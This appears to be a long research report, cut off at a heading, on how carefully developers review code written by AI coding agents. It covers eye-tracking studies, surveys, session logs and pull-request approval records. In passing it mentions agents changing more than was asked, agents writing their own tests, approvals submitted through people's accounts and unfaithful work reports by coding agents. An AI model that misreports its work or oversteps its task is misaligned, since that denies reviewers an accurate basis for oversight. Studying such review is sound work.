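# How Closely Developers Check Agent-Written Code: Review Depth, Comprehension and Rubber-Stamping

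## What checking agent-written code involves

In code review, someone reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. Reviewers look for mistakes, and teams also use review to enforce standards, train newer colleagues and spread knowledge of how a system works. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) dates formal review to 1976, when Michael Fagan described an inspection in which a moderator led a face-to-face meeting, the participants worked through a checklist, and no code went forward until someone had verified the repairs. Open-source contributors could not meet, so they posted their changes to mailing lists instead. After its launch in 2008, GitHub, a website that hosts shared code, popularised the present form, the pull request, which lets others discuss, approve or reject a proposed change before anyone merges it into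 the shared code.

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands. Much of what reviewers see now comes from agents. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* reports GitHub's own count that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Anthropic sells Claude and compiled that figure itself, and GitHub's count treats a two-line change the same as a two-thousand-line one. Neither figure measures how much people reworked the code. Anthropic says its staff concentrate on directing the work, setting intent and "owning final approval". How much checking that approval involves depends on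 what people did at earlier stages of the change.

### The path of a change

An invented example shows what a reviewer can check. A developer at an online shop asks an agent to let customers cancel an order within thirty minutes of placing it. The agent searches the existing code, edits four files, then writes and runs some tests. Its new code takes an order number from the customer's request, finds that order in the database, checks that it is still within the time limit and cancels it. The code never checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, so anyone who enters another customer's order number can cancel that order.

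Developers can first notice problems while the agent is working. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% reported that they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer requested (51%). Developers can spot these errors without reading the code closely, which is probably not enough to catch a missing ownership check.

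While working, the agent may stop to request permission for a step such as running a command or reading a protected file, and the developer allows or refuses it. This is action approval, which concerns the steps the agent takes to produce the code.

When the agent has finished, the developer can read the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, before committing the change (recording it in the project's history). A developer who notices the missing check at this stage can have it added before anyone else spends time on the problem.

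The change then goes into a pull request, where automated checks usually build the program and run its tests, and a colleague reviews it. Following GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, the reviewer opens a tab that lists the changed files, optionally comments on particular lines, and then chooses a verdict. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists the verdicts as comment, approve, or request changes. If the team's rules are met, someone can merge the change even if it still contains a bug, such as one that lets a shop's customers cancel each other's orders.

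Some changes skip part of this path. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a background agent that takes a task from the developer, opens a pull request, pushes its changes and then requests a review. The developer may see nothing until that request arrives, in which case reading the pull request has to replace every earlier check.

### Approving actions and reviewing code

Action approval and code review can fail separately. Suppose that during the cancellation task the agent asks permission to reset the test database, but a wrong setting makes the command run on the live one. If the developer approves it, real orders are destroyed, yet the diff afterwards shows the same four files and no sign of a problem. With the ownership flaw, every command the agent ran was harmless, and the problem is entirely in the code.

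The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully are not especially careful with its permission requests. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The percentages are rough because respondents described their own habits and were not a representative sample.

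### The developer who prompted and the independent reviewer

The developer who prompted the agent knows what the request was and may have followed the work. However, a developer who forgot to mention ownership in the prompt may forget it again when reading the result. An independent reviewer, meaning someone who neither wrote the change nor prompted the agent that wrote it, does not carry over the developer's assumptions but starts with less context. Kamalı and colleagues identify the missing rationale behind a change as the main difficulty for pull-request reviewers, including when the change was written by a human.

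Checking may be even harder when an agent wrote the code, because there may be nobody who can explain a given choice. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, call this opacity. They used language models to label a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from it, largely by hand, of how agents change the practice. The theory is based on what practitioners argue, and the researchers present it as claims for others to test.

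The same team also analysed public pull requests on GitHub. The developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests; the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. GitHub's rules treat the developer as the author. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and a person who assigned GitHub's Copilot agent to an issue cannot approve the resulting pull request. This stricter reading is also better for judging oversight, since a second reader is meant to be someone who did not frame the task.

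### What an approval records

On GitHub, approving a pull request signals that its changes are "ready to merge". *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) lists the stored record of an approval as only an account, a revision (the exact version of the code), a state and a time. Adam Manji is the technical lead of a London start-up that was preparing for an audit of how it protects clients' documents, and he needed to show who had accepted each change. He follows one typical pull request from an engineer's account. It changed 922 lines, and all four commits that made the change carried markers of agent authorship. It passed the required tests, a script brought it up to date with the main code, an approval arrived on that final version, the tests passed again, and the lead's account merged it 0.7 minutes later. GitHub kept the author, the approving account, the approved revision, the test result and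 the merge time, but not which of the 922 lines anyone had read or who had decided to accept them.

An approval from a person's account may not mean that the person approved the change, since agents in Manji's team submitted approvals through people's accounts. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let its AI reviewer submit approvals that count towards a repository's required number. The setting is off by default.

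Three terms help separate approval of a change from the checking behind it. The first, *review depth*, is how much of the change a reviewer reads and reasons about, regardless of the verdict they record. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as attention, distinct from skill and effectiveness, because an expert can skim and a novice can read every line closely and still miss the flaw.

*Comprehension* is the ability to say what code does and why, and to predict its behaviour, well enough for the task at hand. Approving a throwaway script takes less understanding than maintaining a payment system for five years. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, defines the standard for long-lived code as the ability to explain, modify and maintain it safely.

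*Rubber-stamping* is approving a change without the reading or understanding that the approval is taken to certify, whether or not the code turns out to be correct. A reviewer who approves a perfect change unread has rubber-stamped it, while one who studied the cancellation code for an hour and missed the ownership flaw has not. Whether an approval counts as rubber-stamping does depend on what the team expects of reviewers. One of Manji's engineers has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the comments, then decides whether their findings are valid. This engineer gave a rating of 3 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line. By Manji's account, approval means that a person validated the agents' findings and accepted the change. If a client or auditor believes it means that a person read the whole change, they are relying on a reading that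 did not happen.

### Reading, understanding, judging, acting

To catch a flaw in a diff, a reviewer must read the relevant lines, understand what they do, judge that behaviour to be wrong, and act on that judgement. In the shop example, reading means reaching the lines that look up the order, and understanding means seeing that they accept any order number. Judging this to be wrong requires knowing that customers may cancel only their own orders. The diff may not contain that rule, so a reviewer can describe the code accurately and still see nothing wrong with it.

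A check can also fail when the reviewer acts on a problem they have found. The engineer with the review agents approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, which did not block merging, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix.

As probabilities, the steps form a chain, in which the bar means "given that":

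P(caught) = P(read) × P(understood | read) × P(judged wrong | understood) × P(acted | judged wrong)

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a reviewer reads the relevant lines for 90% of flaws, understands the code in 70% of those cases, judges 80% of the flaws in that code to be wrong, and always acts on that judgement. The reviewer then catches about 50% of flaws (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). Reading half as much would halve that to about 25%. Reading every line would raise it only to 56%, whereas improving understanding from 70% to 90% would raise it to 65%. A conscientious reviewer who misses flaws may therefore gain more from a better explanation of the code than from being told to read more of it.

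Multiplying the figures is valid as long as each one refers only to the flaws that got through the previous step. However, the steps are not really independent, so a change in one figure can change the others. A reviewer short of time reads fewer lines and also reads them faster. If understanding drops to 0.5 when reading drops to 0.45, the share of flaws caught falls to 18%. Later steps also affect earlier ones, since a reviewer who spots something odd tends to go back and read more closely. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners describing both tendencies, with polished code making them lower their guard and suspicion making them slow down.

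Adding a second checker calls for similar caution. Two people who each catch half the flaws would together catch 75% if their misses were unrelated, but only 50% if they missed the same ones. Manji sees this risk in how his engineer works, because someone who only vets the problems an agent reports can easily miss whatever the agent missed.

Reviewers can also find flaws by running the code. The engineer in Manji's team ran one test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had passed. Besides missing flaws, reviewers can wrongly reject good code, an error the four-step chain leaves out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measure how verifiable an agent's output is by how often a person's verdict agrees with the correct one, so rejecting good code also lowers the score.

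### Four terms for how people rely on machines

In research on automation, *automation bias* means treating an automated system's output as a substitute for one's own checking. For example, a reviewer might read in the agent's summary that customers can cancel "their orders" and so never look for a check that the customer owns the order.

*Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less closely because it has usually been right. It builds up over time, as when a reviewer skims an agent's thirty-first change because the first thirty were sound. Automation bias, by contrast, can appear on the first day.

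*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a request or warning they see repeatedly. It can happen whatever the person thinks of the agent. A developer who has clicked "allow" forty times in an afternoon may click it again before taking in what the next command would do.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how often the system is right, so it can be high or low. If an agent gets nearly every text correction right but often makes mistakes on access rules, a reviewer with calibrated trust approves the corrections quickly and reads the access rules line by line. Too little trust is also miscalibrated, and it leads the reviewer to spend hours re-checking sound work.

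## How developers read generated code: eye-tracking and editor logs

Instruments can observe reading more directly than the other three steps in catching a flaw. An eye tracker, a camera unit attached to a monitor, records many times a second where a person is looking on the screen, and software matches each position to a file and line of code. Editor logs record keystrokes, accepted suggestions and opened files. They cover many more people for much longer, but they don't show where anyone looked. In the laboratory, developers tend to look longer at code when they believe an AI wrote it, but it is much less clear that they read it more carefully or find more of its flaws.

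### What an eye tracker measures

A reader's eyes rest on one point, typically for 200 milliseconds or more, and then jump to another. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. People take in almost everything they read during fixations. Before an experiment, researchers mark out areas of interest on the screen, such as one function or the test file, to add up the fixations and saccades within each.

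Total fixation time is the number of fixations in an area multiplied by their average length, so forty fixations of 250 milliseconds on the online shop's cancellation code come to ten seconds. This is a fair measure of how long someone attended to the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Chandrika and others in which time spent fixating on buggy code correlated with the number of bugs found. But people also look longer at a bug once they have noticed it, so causation could run in either direction. A reviewer may also spend those ten seconds confused by the code rather than reasoning about it.

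Saccade length is the distance the eye jumps, usually measured in pixels. Khojah and colleagues take short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line inspection and long ones as a sign of skimming. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) expected reviewers who distrusted a change to search it in a less organised way and therefore make shorter jumps. Short saccades could therefore indicate either careful reading or inefficient searching.

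A gaze path is the order of a person's fixations. It can show that a reviewer followed a call to another function, returned to a puzzling line, or never reached the bottom of the file. Researchers mostly interpret gaze paths by looking at plots of individual sessions, so the paths are better for illustrating a way of reading than for establishing how common it is.

None of these measures deals well with missing code. The flaw in the shop example is a missing check, so there is no line for the reviewer to look at. An eye tracker might record twenty seconds on the line that fetches the order whether or not the reviewer realised that anyone could cancel the order.

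### An AI label on human-written code

Khojah and colleagues tested how developers read code when only their belief about who wrote it changes. The 32 participants came from 20 software organisations in two European countries and averaged seven years' industry experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. All the code came from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects, so the researchers could be confident that people had written it.

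The researchers asked participants to imagine a company that let its developers generate code with an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled it. The chatbot was fictional, and the researchers put its label on one or two blocks in two of the four files. The blocks ranged from a couple of lines to a whole function. Some participants saw a given block with the label and others saw the same block without it.

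The label increased total fixation time by an estimated 39%, with a 95% credible interval of 9% to 75% (the range that, according to the statistical model, has a 95% probability of containing the true effect). These percentages are converted from the model's logarithmic scale, on which the effect was 0.33 and the interval 0.09 to 0.56. They describe the label's general effect, which the model adjusts for each block of code. The difference was negligible for very short code. On a six-line block with nested conditions, reviewers spent about 5 seconds more, on top of 15. On a 25-line block they spent 15 seconds more, a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 1 second of fixation per line to 1.6.

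The label did not change saccade length overall (effect 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). The average jump was between 85 and 110 pixels with or without it. On the two shortest blocks, the label shifted saccade length by 20 to 25 pixels, about the width of one word, but in opposite directions. Many participants said in interviews that they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they spent longer on it without being more thorough.

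That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. If one reviewer reads a block line by line once and another does so twice, their saccades will be about the same length, but the second will have twice the fixation time, and most people would call the second review more thorough. Some of the extra seconds in the experiment may have been rereading. Saccade length also seems to vary little. Bertram and colleagues, who used a different programming language and different participants, measured averages of 102 and 104 pixels for their two conditions. Saccade length may depend as much on how code is laid out on a screen as on how closely someone is reading. Still, the narrow interval makes it unlikely that the label turned skimmers into line-by-line readers, or the reverse.

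The researchers planted faults in all four files, such as wrong variables and wrong conditions, along with stylistic problems, to give reviewers something plausible to object to. But they did not score who found what, and they told participants that they would not be assessing performance. The experiment therefore does not show whether the extra 15 seconds on the 25-line block led anyone to a fault.

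The setting was also simpler than most reviews of agents' work. Each file was new and stood alone, with no tests and no links to other files. The effect of a label probably also depends on its contrast with unlabelled code. A label can draw attention to a block when the rest of the file is supposedly human work, but it would not make a block stand out on a team whose agents write nearly all the code.

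### What reviewers did with the prompt

Besides the word "AI", each label included the tool's name, a time, and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers added the prompt mainly for realism, but 14 of the 32 participants reported using it in their review.

Five participants treated the prompt as a requirement and checked whether the code met it, with their gaze moving back and forth between the two. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, then reading the code and looking back at the prompt less often. Two did both. Comparing prompt and code can expose mismatches like the one in a labelled function whose prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, while the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit.

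This complicates the main result, because the extra fixation time may come partly from reading the prompt and comparing it with the code, not only from suspicion of AI.

Independent reviewers who check code against the prompt can also lose the advantage of not sharing the developer's assumptions, because they too won't check for a rule that the prompt leaves out, such as the shop's ownership rule. The prompt is probably most useful for finding places where the AI misunderstood the request. A few participants also judged the prompt itself, and one commented in the review that it was unclear.

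The interviews suggest that people's beliefs about who wrote the code also changed what they looked for. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, though some of them still glanced at the labelled parts for obvious mistakes. The other twelve said their criteria changed in different ways depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less expected logic errors and tried to work out how the code would behave. One developer who trusted it less spent about two minutes on the first labelled block of a file and later returned to the second. Across all participants, however, no gaze pattern distinguished those who changed their criteria from those who did not. Reading time alone would not show whether a reviewer was checking variable names or the conditions for cancelling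 an order.

### Whether looking longer means finding more

Three other laboratory studies did score the outcome. Two are older than today's coding agents, and the third is not about AI at all.

Bertram and colleagues had ten computer science students review six bug fixes in jFreeChart, a large Java library for drawing charts. They randomly labelled each fix as the work of either an automatic repair tool or an invented developer. Total time and saccade length hardly differed between the two labels, but students looked more at the surrounding code when the fix was credited to a person and more at the tests when it was credited to a machine. The researchers suggest that the students, who rated the machine-labelled fixes as less readable, may have relied on the tests instead. For the overall shift, the paper reports an F of 2.149 with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom, well below the roughly 6.6 needed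 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Either the paper misprints the figures or the evidence for the shift is weaker than it claims.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 people from a university to find and repair errors in three small Java programs containing code generated by Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. In a program that modelled a zoo, for example, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers. Participants could run the programs and use Copilot. The researchers told half of them where the code came from. Of the 14 they did not tell, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised it was AI-generated.

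In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed the same six jFreeChart fixes that Bertram and colleagues had used, but with labels giving the urgency of the fix and the seniority of its author. The study shows how a different kind of label affects reading time. It should not serve as evidence about AI-written code, because its two references to Copilot don't match the experiment it reports. One is a sentence in the method section about participants fixing bugs with Copilot, and the other is a figure caption comparing Copilot with a human peer.

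| Study | Conditions compared | Time per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertram and colleagues | Fix labelled as by machine or by person | 348 s or 350 s in total | 65% or 60% correct verdicts; difference within chance |
| Tang and colleagues | Told or not told that Copilot wrote the code | 254 s or 207 s of fixation | 58% or 45% of bugs fixed |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Fix labelled high or low priority | 271 s or 236 s of fixation | 70% or 63% correct verdicts; difference within chance |

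Only the group that knew about Copilot both looked longer and clearly did better. The extra reading may have helped, but these participants also searched through the code more often (4.6 times per task against 2.8) and used Copilot more (11.2 times against 6.1). The evidence for both differences is weak, though either might explain the extra repairs. The study made many comparisons among 28 people and accepted several as "partially" significant at a 10% threshold, where false positives are common. Its participants were also repairing the code and often ran the program to see what it printed, which someone reading a diff may not do.

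In the priority experiment, people looked longer at fixes labelled high-priority but were not clearly more accurate. With 222 reviews, a real improvement of seven percentage points could have gone undetected. People also rated the same code higher for overall quality when it was labelled high-priority rather than low-priority. The author's seniority had no measurable effect on time or accuracy, but it did affect which parts of the code people looked at. An "AI-generated" label may work partly like an urgency label, by indicating that a change deserves attention, whatever the reader thinks of AI.

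Raw eye-tracking figures from different laboratories are not comparable. The average fixation on the six jFreeChart fixes lasted about 230 to 250 milliseconds in one experiment and about 645 in the other. A difference that large probably comes from the equipment and the software that decides when a fixation begins and ends. Comparisons are therefore useful mainly within a study, and eye-tracking data can't be used to set a standard number of seconds per line for a careful review.

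### Checking while the code is being written

Participants in all these experiments received finished code, but in ordinary work, developers using AI switch between writing, prompting and checking. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2022) measured how much of that time developers spend checking. They gave 21 programmers a short task to complete with the August 2022 version of Copilot, which suggested code in grey text as the programmer typed. Sessions averaged 12 minutes. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their session and labelled every stretch with an activity, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion.

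Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity; writing new code took about 14%. Verifying suggestions, waiting for them, writing prompts, editing Copilot's output and putting off checks until later together took 51.5%. Programmers differed widely, and the figures depend on participants recognising their own thoughts on a video. But they labelled their activities within minutes of finishing, which is better evidence than asking people weeks later how carefully they check.

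The study also shows why a log of accepted suggestions is a poor record of reading. Participants accepted a suggestion before properly checking it 61 times, either to see it with syntax highlighting or to let Copilot finish a longer piece that made sense only as a whole. Their most likely next step was to go back and verify it, and they later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. A log that timed only the interval between suggestion and acceptance would not distinguish a programmer who accepts quickly and reads afterwards from one who never reads.

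Coding agents usually change the code before the developer reads it, often across several files. The reading that matters therefore happens after the event a log is most likely to record.

### What the logs of agent sessions leave out

The large log studies available so far don't measure how closely developers read generated code. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of editor records from 800 developers, half of them AI users, with about 152 million logged actions. It found that AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more. The study covers productivity, code quality, editing, reuse and context switching, but not time spent reading diffs. The extra deletion could result from careful checking as easily as from careless acceptance.

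Studies of agent sessions come a little closer, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises two of them. In 11,579 sessions from the editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Tang and others (2026) found that developers handed part of the work of understanding and validating code to the agent. If that is common, developers no longer do some of the reading that an eye tracker would record. Baumann and others analysed 6,000 sessions in which developers ran agents from a command line, and found that only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final commits.

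A figure like the 44% can be low because agents rewrote their own code, so it does not show that people read the output closely and rejected most of it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses logs of agent sessions, defines an agent's coding efficiency as the lines that survive into the commit divided by all the lines the agent produced, including those it later rewrote itself. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 60 of them after a failed test, and commits the remaining 40 along with the 60 new ones. It has produced 160 lines, of which 100 survive, so its efficiency is 62.5% even if no person read any of the code. The other quantities the paper measures directly from the logs are the length of the session and of each tool call, the amount of text going in and out of the model, and the files the agent touched.

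No published log study appears to measure how long developers look at an agent's diff, in total or per line. The laboratory pattern, in which developers look longer with uncertain gains, therefore remains untested in everyday agent work.

Editor logs could probably give a rough estimate of how long developers spend reading agent-written code. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a study by Minelli and others, from before AI assistants, which used records of programmers' actions in an editor to estimate that they spent about 70% of their time reading, navigating and otherwise understanding code. A similar estimate for agent-written code would need the editor to record when a diff was open, which lines were visible and when the developer scrolled. Even then, time on screen would only set an upper limit on reading time, because a diff can stay open while the developer is away.

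## What developers say they check and what they do

Logs do not show how long developers spend reading an agent's diff, so researchers mostly ask them. In surveys, about half of developers say they check AI-written code carefully or every time. That figure depends heavily on how the question is worded, and the researchers running these surveys did not observe anyone at work.

### What agent users report

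Wu and colleagues surveyed their 203 agent users in August and September 2026 about the past month, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Asked how they reviewed it, 63% said they compared the result with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% focused on understanding the approach behind the changes. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

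In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. At least 42 respondents must have agreed with this and also said that they carefully review most or all of the code. Some may read every line and fall behind. Others probably mean something else by careful review, such as reading only the parts that look risky. Half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is rubber-stamping if their team takes approval to mean that the reviewer understands the code.

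Online surveys also attract bots and careless respondents. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions. They excluded 251 of these because the respondents, recruited through social media or referrals, finished in under 13 minutes, while pilot participants typically took 24. The main results were in the same direction for the remaining social media and referral respondents as for those from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies.

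### Approving actions without a close look

Wu and colleagues also asked how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was highest for access to the internet and outside tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%), so respondents took some account of risk.

The gap between the careful code reviewers and everyone else, 61% against 67%, is small and has a wide margin of error. If the 67% is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the careful reviewers runs from about 45% to 74%. The survey neither shows nor rules out that care with code carries over to actions.

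Diff inspection was more clearly linked to what respondents approved. Those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or regulated data, changing deployment or production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. Another possible reason is that respondents can easily tell whether they inspected a diff, whereas each has to decide what counts as reviewing carefully. These links are tentative, because only six of the 76 that the researchers tested between review practices and action types survived correction for the number of tests. One of the six is also hard to explain, since people who consulted documentation were more likely to approve access to secrets without close review.

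Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. A glance may be enough for a familiar, harmless command, so this isn't always a lapse. Many agents also let users approve certain commands in advance, which the survey did not cover.

Respondents who knew of past problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of all respondents, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords written into it. Of those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers of safety-critical systems, where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven action types.

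These figures don't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Someone who uses agents all day probably hears of more incidents and also gets more permission requests. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for the recruitment channel. The odds of often approving actions without close review were still 2.8 times as high in the group that knew of incidents (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). But they could not adjust for unmeasured factors such as workload. People who approve freely may also run into more incidents as a result. Or developers who know the risks may prefer to let the agent run and watch it, stepping in when something goes wrong. Only 46 people were in the group that knew of no incidents, so the 43% is uncertain.

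### Distrust and checking

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) describes a larger gap, between distrusting AI code and checking it. Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025, most of them in software engineering, and reported that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing. Sonar sells code-review software, so it benefits if companies believe developers check too little.

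Both numbers come from five-point agreement scales and depend on counting only those who chose "completely agree". The 96% is everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust AI code to be correct, so it includes people with mild reservations. Another 27% somewhat agreed that they always check, bringing total agreement to 75%, and 14% disagreed. Still, at least 48% neither fully trusted AI code nor completely agreed that they always check it. That combination can be reasonable, since 88% said their team or company used AI for prototypes and experiments, and a developer with calibrated trust might leave a throwaway script unchecked.

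The wording changed as the 48% figure spread. The survey's statement was "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it." Sonar (2026) dropped "always" in its press release headline, which said that only 48% "verify" AI output. ITPro, a technology news site, reported that fewer than half say they "review" it before committing. In another part of the survey, 95% said they spent at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. The same respondents can therefore yield a figure of 48%, 75% or 95%.

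### Running the code instead of reading it

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked researchers who program to describe one recent task and how they decided the AI's output was acceptable. Of 506 usable accounts from July and August 2025, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output and 19.4% reading the code. Another 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% mentioned review by another person.

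The 19.4% who mentioned reading is far below the 56% of agent users who said they inspect diffs, but the two groups did different work. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed mainly people at American universities, 62% of whom used ChatGPT as their main tool. Their respondents also described their checks in their own words, while the agent users answered a multiple-choice question. O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks people mentioned, so someone who wrote only about looking at a plot was not counted as having run the code, although they must have run it to get the plot. The 19.4% and the other counts are therefore lower bounds.

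Running the code can be a strong check. One researcher made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out, then ran the AI's code on them. Others compared results with published figures or hand calculations. For a cosmetic change to a plot, looking at the plot may be enough. However, 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging mentioned no check other than running the code. Respondents typically checked whether the original error had gone, which does not show whether the fix broke something else. One researcher wrote that the longer or more complicated a task gets, "the less I read it".

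In the online shop, a developer who tests the new feature by placing an order and cancelling it will see it work. The flaw appears only when someone tries to cancel another customer's order, and a developer who has forgotten the ownership rule is unlikely to try that. Running the agent's own tests may not help either. Wang and colleagues argue that when an AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the developer has to check whether they capture what was intended.

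O'Brien and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how confident the researchers they studied were in their checking and how many checking methods they reported (0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Confidence in checking was more closely related to confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in the person's ability to do the task alone (0.30). Asking people how sure they are that they checked well may therefore partly measure how much they trust the tool.

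### What recordings and session logs add

The most direct way to check what developers report is to observe them. In the AI-label experiment by Khojah and colleagues, many reviewers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not clearly support this. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19% longer.

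Other studies have recorded many of the checks that people report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) summarises several of these studies. Barke and others describe programmers inspecting Copilot's code, running it, using automatic analysis and looking up documentation. Chen and others observed developers asking agents to run code, show their changes and explain where they had made edits. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), which combines behavioural analysis with interviews, describes a "trust but verify" sequence in which developers use the AI's suggestions but remain critical of them. These studies show that developers make such checks, but not how often they do so in everyday work.

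Observation can also expose weak checks that a survey would probably miss. In a study by Ferdowsi and others, a participant relied on a comment in the generated code that described behaviour the code did not have. That person could honestly have said in a survey that they had read the code.

*SWE-chat* covers everyday work at a larger scale, with almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who opted in to logging. Users objected to the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure, and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. This is consistent with the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 57% said they watched the agent and stepped in when needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was common in both groups, with about 69% of the logged sessions and 79% of the survey's respondents using it.

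However, these logs record users' objections, not whether they read the code. A user who studies a diff for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong may leave the same trace as one who never opens it. Users may also object because they ran the program and saw it fail. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the lines it produced ended up in the commit, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. *SWE-chat* suggests that the agent's output may have suited the task better or that users may have scrutinised it less.

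The same problem affects attempts to classify users from their sessions. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to look for checking habits in the prompts people send to agents. Its scale puts asking for tests, requesting diffs and reporting bugs at the high end, and "implicit trust, no checking" at the low end. A developer who reads every diff in an editor without mentioning it to the agent could be rated at the low end.

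Logs and surveys partly agree on how developers approve agent actions. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This is consistent with some developers approving freely and relying on stepping in later. The records do not show how closely people read the requests they approve by hand.

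The remaining survey findings rest on self-report alone. They include how much agent-written code people review carefully, how many inspect diffs, and how closely they look at individual permission requests. They also include the links between knowing of incidents and approving freely, and between distrusting AI code and not always checking it.

### Why answers and behaviour can differ

Developers know they are supposed to review code, and some will describe the habit they think they ought to have, which is a form of social desirability bias. The surveys by Wu and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues were anonymous, which should reduce this bias, but neither team measured how much remained. If it affected the answers, the 52% who claim careful review is probably too high, and the 64% who admit to approving actions without close review is probably too low. Open questions can produce the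 opposite error, because people who write short answers leave out checks they made.

Respondents may also understand the question differently. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* that earlier studies ask whether people verify, double-check, assess or inspect code. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's plan before the results are in. It builds on a survey of 163 software professionals in Finland that asked about "validation", defined as anything meant to increase a person's confidence that the code matches their intent. That definition includes running the program once or asking a second AI to review the code, so two developers could both truthfully say that they always validate AI code even if one reads every line and the other reads none.

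Määttä and colleagues also cite evidence that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task. Under a deadline, a developer can stop reading the code but keep running it, and still honestly say they check everything.

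## What pull request records show about shallow approval

GitHub records when a pull request opens, every comment and new version of the code, and the account behind each verdict. Researchers can use these records to measure how people approve agent-written code in ordinary work, across hundreds of thousands of changes, without relying on developers' self-reports. The records show that people write little feedback, and that at one company they wrote less as agents wrote more of the code. They do not show how many approvals are rubber stamps, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing to say leaves almost the same record as one who reads nothing.

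### Six measures and what they miss

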